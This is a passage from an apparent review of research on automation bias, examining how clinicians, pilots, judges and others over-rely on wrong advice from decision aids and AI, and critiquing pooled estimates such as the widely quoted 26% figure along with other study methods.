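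Zerilli and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that where a machine performs substantially better than people at part of a task, operators should be "effectively barred from interfering with the machine's outputs". They think people should concentrate on the parts that need judgment or empathy. Most of the judges who overruled the bail algorithm in Angelova's study would have done better under such a rule.

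Before banning people from overriding a machine, it is hard to know that the machine is better than they are for every group it is used on, and that it will stay better. A ban would have stopped the hotline workers from making up for the faulty child-welfare scores before the county found the fault. A ban also faces a legal obstacle. Zerilli and colleagues explain that British law gives many decisions to a particular official, who may be acting unlawfully if they follow an algorithm without considering the case.

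Human overseers are often expected both to correct individual cases and to notice when a system has deteriorated. They can do the first when they have other information, as the hotline workers did, but the second is much harder. After the heart-sound experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

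Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving hospitals and manufacturers more of the responsibility for noticing when an AI stops working properly. If an AI that usually reports a murmur in 20 of every 100 patients suddenly reports one in only three, a doctor who sees four patients that morning probably won't notice. Software that counts results across the whole hospital could raise an alarm within days, even if nobody already distrusted the AI.

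## Reviews and pooled estimates

Experiments with a few dozen participants can easily overstate or understate an effect. Systematic reviewers try to reduce this error by collecting every study that meets stated criteria. In a meta-analysis, they also combine the results into one estimate. Researchers have reviewed automation bias several times but have found few studies similar enough to combine.

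### The 26% figure

The review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt gives a widely quoted estimate that people who received wrong advice from a clinical decision aid were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people without the aid. According to Goddard's thesis, she searched five databases in 2009 and 2010 and found 74 relevant studies among 13,821 papers. Thirty of the studies were in healthcare and 26 in aviation, but only four of the 74 contributed to the 26% estimate.

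Participants in three of the four studies (Hillson 1995, Tsai 2003 and Southern 2009) read electrocardiograms with or without a wrong computer interpretation. In the fourth (Sowan 2006), health workers looked for errors in drug infusions for children.

| Experiment | Wrong decisions with the aid | Wrong decisions without it | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 (1.02–1.51) |
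| Southern | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 (1.05–2.37) |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 (0.92–1.87) |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 (0.96–1.48) |
| **All four** | **231 of 427 (54%)** | **172 of 407 (42%)** | **1.26 (1.11–1.44)** |

A relative risk of 1.26 means that the error rate with wrong advice was 1.26 times the rate without the aid. It does not mean 26 extra errors in every 100 decisions. If unaided people would get 20% of a set of cases wrong, wrong advice on those cases would raise the rate to

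**20% × 1.26 = 25.2%**

or about five extra errors per 100. The interval puts the new rate between about 22% and 29%. These errors arise only where the aid is wrong. If that happens in one case in 20, they come to about one extra error in every 385 cases, before subtracting the errors that right advice prevents.

The 26% increase is a poor guide to the effect of other aids. It can't hold for every electrocardiogram either, because if people misread one more than about 79% of the time unaided, a 26% increase would push their error rate above 100%. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, faulty alerts made students 1.6 times as likely to miss a dangerous order and 8.7 times as likely to withhold a safe drug. The software and the students were the same in both cases, and the ratios differed largely because the students rarely withheld safe drugs without the software.

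The pooled estimate also depends on how Goddard counted errors. Tsai's trainees were almost twice as likely to make the same mistake as the computer if they could see its answer. Goddard's counts for the same experiment give a ratio of only 1.19. The two sets of figures evidently cover different decisions, and using Tsai's would have raised the pooled estimate.

Her interval is probably too narrow as well, because she counted decisions rather than people and treated them all as independent. Southern's 210 decisions seem to have come from 105 doctors, each counted twice, and a doctor who gets one decision wrong is more likely to get the other wrong too. Sowan's experiment is an odd one to include because it compared computer-generated orders with handwritten ones, not advice with no advice, though leaving it out only lowers the estimate to about 1.25.

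Goddard found that the four results varied no more than they would by chance. But with so few studies, a test for variation would detect only large differences.

She considered a change from a right answer to a wrong one the clearest sign of automation bias, but she did not pool the studies that reported such changes because they had no control group. In four studies, such changes occurred in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of the four, Berner (2003), there were 21 such changes in 272 cases. People in that study were more likely to follow wrong advice when the screen displayed it prominently.

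*Stuck on Suggestions* still used the 26% figure in 2026, but credited it to David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, whose review had only cited it from an earlier, small meta-analysis. Readers who see the figure credited to both sources could think it comes from two separate meta-analyses.

### How hard the advice is to check

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey wrote that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, examined whether automation bias is also limited to these conditions. They screened 890 papers and kept 40, only six of them from healthcare. In all 40, participants could check the automation and do the task without it.

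For each task, the reviewers noted whether people had other work to do and rated its verification complexity, or how hard it is to confirm that the automation is right. They found automation bias in people with only one task, typically when the task was diagnosis rather than monitoring and the advice was hard to check.

Verification complexity, the difficulty of checking an answer, is different from the difficulty of the task. Most people take a while to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 3,599, but they can quickly confirm that 59 × 61 is correct. There is no similarly quick way to check a computer's diagnosis of an ambiguous scan.

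The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Parasuraman and Manzey's statement was about complacency, which researchers have mostly studied in monitoring tasks, where failures are usually easy to recognise.

Verification complexity also affects whether over-reliance is unreasonable. In the inequality for when checking is worthwhile, a harder check takes more effort (a higher c) and is less likely to reveal the error (a lower d), so accepting the advice unchecked is more reasonable. If Lyell and Coiera are right, people over-rely most when advice is hard to check, which is also when over-reliance is easiest to justify.

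The idea that people over-rely more on automated advice when it is hard to check is more convincing than the evidence for it. Few of the 40 studies reviewed reported whether errors were significantly more common with the aid than in a control condition. When advice is hard to check, the task is often hard to do unaided, so people given wrong advice will make many errors whether or not it influenced them.

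Experiments that vary the effort of checking within a single task are a better test. In the label-checking experiment with 2,784 people, extra effort made participants less likely to correct the AI's mistakes. The AutoCAMS students checked slightly less completely when checking took more steps. The longer drug lists in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues did not test this, because each drug was as easy to look up as on a short list.

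*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a finding by Heudel and colleagues that automation bias was particularly pronounced in ambiguous cases and rare conditions. In such cases, a doctor has little to check the advice against.

Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing people's cognitive load. Software can do this by opening the relevant page of a guideline, which makes checking easier. But if it also removes the need to think about the case, it may only make a doctor more confident in a mistake. In a study by Ong and colleagues, also described in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without conversational AI. With the AI they felt less burdened and more confident, even in cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

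### Explanations and verification effort

Romeo and Conti's review in *AI & Society* covers 35 experimental studies of AI-supported decisions from 2015 to April 2025. The studies had 19,774 participants in total, but 60% of them came from just two, Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey (9,000) and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's teacher experiments (2,854), so the evidence is less broad than the total suggests.

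Romeo and Conti, who did not pool the results, conclude that explanations may make an AI system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Both long and short explanations can cause problems. In a study of 1,403 people making hiring decisions, Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that complex explanations increased mental load. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) studied 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants and found that explanations with little information were especially misleading when the AI was wrong.

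Verification complexity, or how hard the advice is to check, could explain why these results differ from those of the maze experiments, in which explanations helped when they made checking easier. A complex explanation may take too long to assess, and one that contains very little information gives people nothing to check.

Romeo and Conti think the most promising remedy is for people to put more effort into verifying automated advice. They rely mainly on an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in which 93 people selected job candidates using an AI dashboard. Those who examined the recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Telling people about possible AI errors made them check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision did not.

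The link between thoroughness and accuracy doesn't show that checking caused the better decisions, since careful people may also be better judges of candidates. In the same experiment, participants checked less when the dashboard reduced each candidate to a single matching score, yet their decisions were no worse. Requiring them to check more might not have improved their decisions.

The review also adds to the mixed evidence on whether it helps people to answer before seeing advice. Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own view. In experiments by Cabitza and colleagues (2023), doctors who saw the AI's advice first were more accurate overall but more easily misled when it was wrong. The better order for these doctors would depend on how often the AI was right.

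### People and AI compared with either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether people working with AI do better than the better of the two alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone.

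The losses occurred in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks had more favourable results. People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The CORA physicians followed this pattern, doing better with the AI than on their own but worse than the AI alone.

Automation bias may be only a small part of this shortfall, because people also lose accuracy by rejecting correct advice. The CORA physicians lost more accuracy that way than by accepting wrong advice. For a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an aid, the comparison with doctors alone matters most. The comparison with whichever is more accurate alone, the doctors or the software, matters if the hospital is considering letting the software decide.

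### Comparing the fields

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. Across some of the main experiments, they also vary with the researchers' choice of comparator.

| Task | Participants | Comparator | How often the aid was wrong | Result when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flying | 80 students | People without the aid | 12% of events | 38 points more unannounced events missed |
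| Flying in icing | 27 pilots | Pilots without the aid | Varied by the researchers | 59 points more stalls |
| Life-support control | 56 engineering students | People without the aid | 5% of diagnoses | 36 points more wrong repairs |
| Prescribing | 120 medical students | The same students without alerts | 50% of scenarios with alerts | 29 points more dangerous orders missed, 57 points more safe drugs withheld |
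| Prescribing | 26 GPs | Their own first answers | 30% of cases | About a third of right answers abandoned |
| Questions on skin disease | 46 physicians | Their own first answers | 12.5% of answers | 35% of right answers abandoned |
| Reading mammograms | 10 screening readers | Their own readings without AI | At least 28 of 60 cases | Sensitivity 32 points lower for cancers the AI missed |
| Dismissing a teacher | 1,509 citizens and 1,345 civil servants | The same score from human experts | No right answer | Between 4 points less and 1 point more adherence |

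Public decision-makers appear almost immune to automation bias mostly because of how it was measured. Among the studies of these decision-makers, only the teacher experiment compared an algorithm's advice with a human's. Gaube and colleagues made the same comparison with doctors and found no significant difference in their accuracy either.

Romeo and Conti nevertheless list the teacher experiment among three studies that challenge automation bias, and describe all three as evidence about experts, although more than half of the experiment's participants were ordinary citizens.

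The Dane County bail trial compared a public official's decisions with and without an aid, and found a much smaller effect than most of those in the table. But its 5.6-point rise in agreement covers both right and wrong recommendations, so it doesn't show how easily the judge could be misled.

The GPs and the skin-disease physicians abandoned similar shares of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. Although the GPs used a simple simulator and the physicians used a language model, both groups had to answer before seeing the advice. The similarity could be a coincidence, but it is some evidence against assuming that newer technology must be more misleading.

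Differences between people are easiest to see within a single study, because participants judge similar cases and are scored the same way. In an experiment by Bond and colleagues (2018), reported by Romeo and Conti, wrong automated diagnoses reduced cardiology fellows' accuracy in reading electrocardiograms from about 85% to 42%, and other physicians' accuracy from 86% to 27%. Since the two groups started with nearly equal accuracy, the larger fall among non-specialists probably reflects how they handled wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues likewise found that experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did.

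Comparisons between studies are less reliable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found weaker or no evidence of automation bias when experts worked on tasks from their own field, but studies of experts usually also differ from studies of online workers in the task, the stakes and the quality of the aid.

### Definitions, small samples and missing results

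Reviewers disagree about which errors to count. Goddard examines automation bias and complacency separately, while Romeo and Conti treat the terms as interchangeable. Gadala (2017), in the thesis *Automation bias*, uses the term for any decision error that people make with a tool but would not make without it. By that definition, a radiologist who misses a cancer because the tool's false marks took up her time shows automation bias, even if she distrusted every mark.

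*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow an aid without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they know of that evidence and follow the aid anyway. The AutoCAMS experiments could reveal both forms, while the teacher experiment could reveal mainly the strong form.

Studies of AI advice use several measures of influence. Some count agreement with wrong recommendations, and others count complete changes of answer. A third measure, for numerical estimates, is the weight of advice:

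**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the AI estimates 40%, and she settles on 30%, the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0.5 whether the true figure was 20% or 40%, so a high weight shows that advice influenced someone, but not whether it misled them.

Many of the studies are also small. Twelve of the 35 in Romeo and Conti's review had fewer than 50 participants. Suppose a researcher compares two groups of 20 people, each making one decision, with an error rate near 50%. The groups' error rates must differ by about 31 percentage points to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. If the true difference is ten points, every significant result exaggerates it at least threefold, and journals may be less likely to publish the results that don't reach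 significance.

Reviewers can sometimes detect missing results with a funnel plot, which shows whether small studies report suspiciously large effects. Goddard drew one but had too few studies to interpret it. She also noted that the studies she reviewed had usually found automation bias incidentally. That may have reduced publication bias, because researchers had no reason to leave a study unpublished over a result they weren't looking for. But they also had little reason to report how often people followed wrong advice, so published papers may omit those counts.

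Search methods can make this worse. Romeo and Conti searched for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance", so they may have missed studies that found neither and didn't use those terms. They also excluded conference papers, although computer scientists publish much of their work on AI advice at conferences. A table showing whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right in each case would let reviewers calculate reliance from any experiment in which participants answer before and after seeing the advice, whatever terms the researchers used. Such a table can be reconstructed for CORA.
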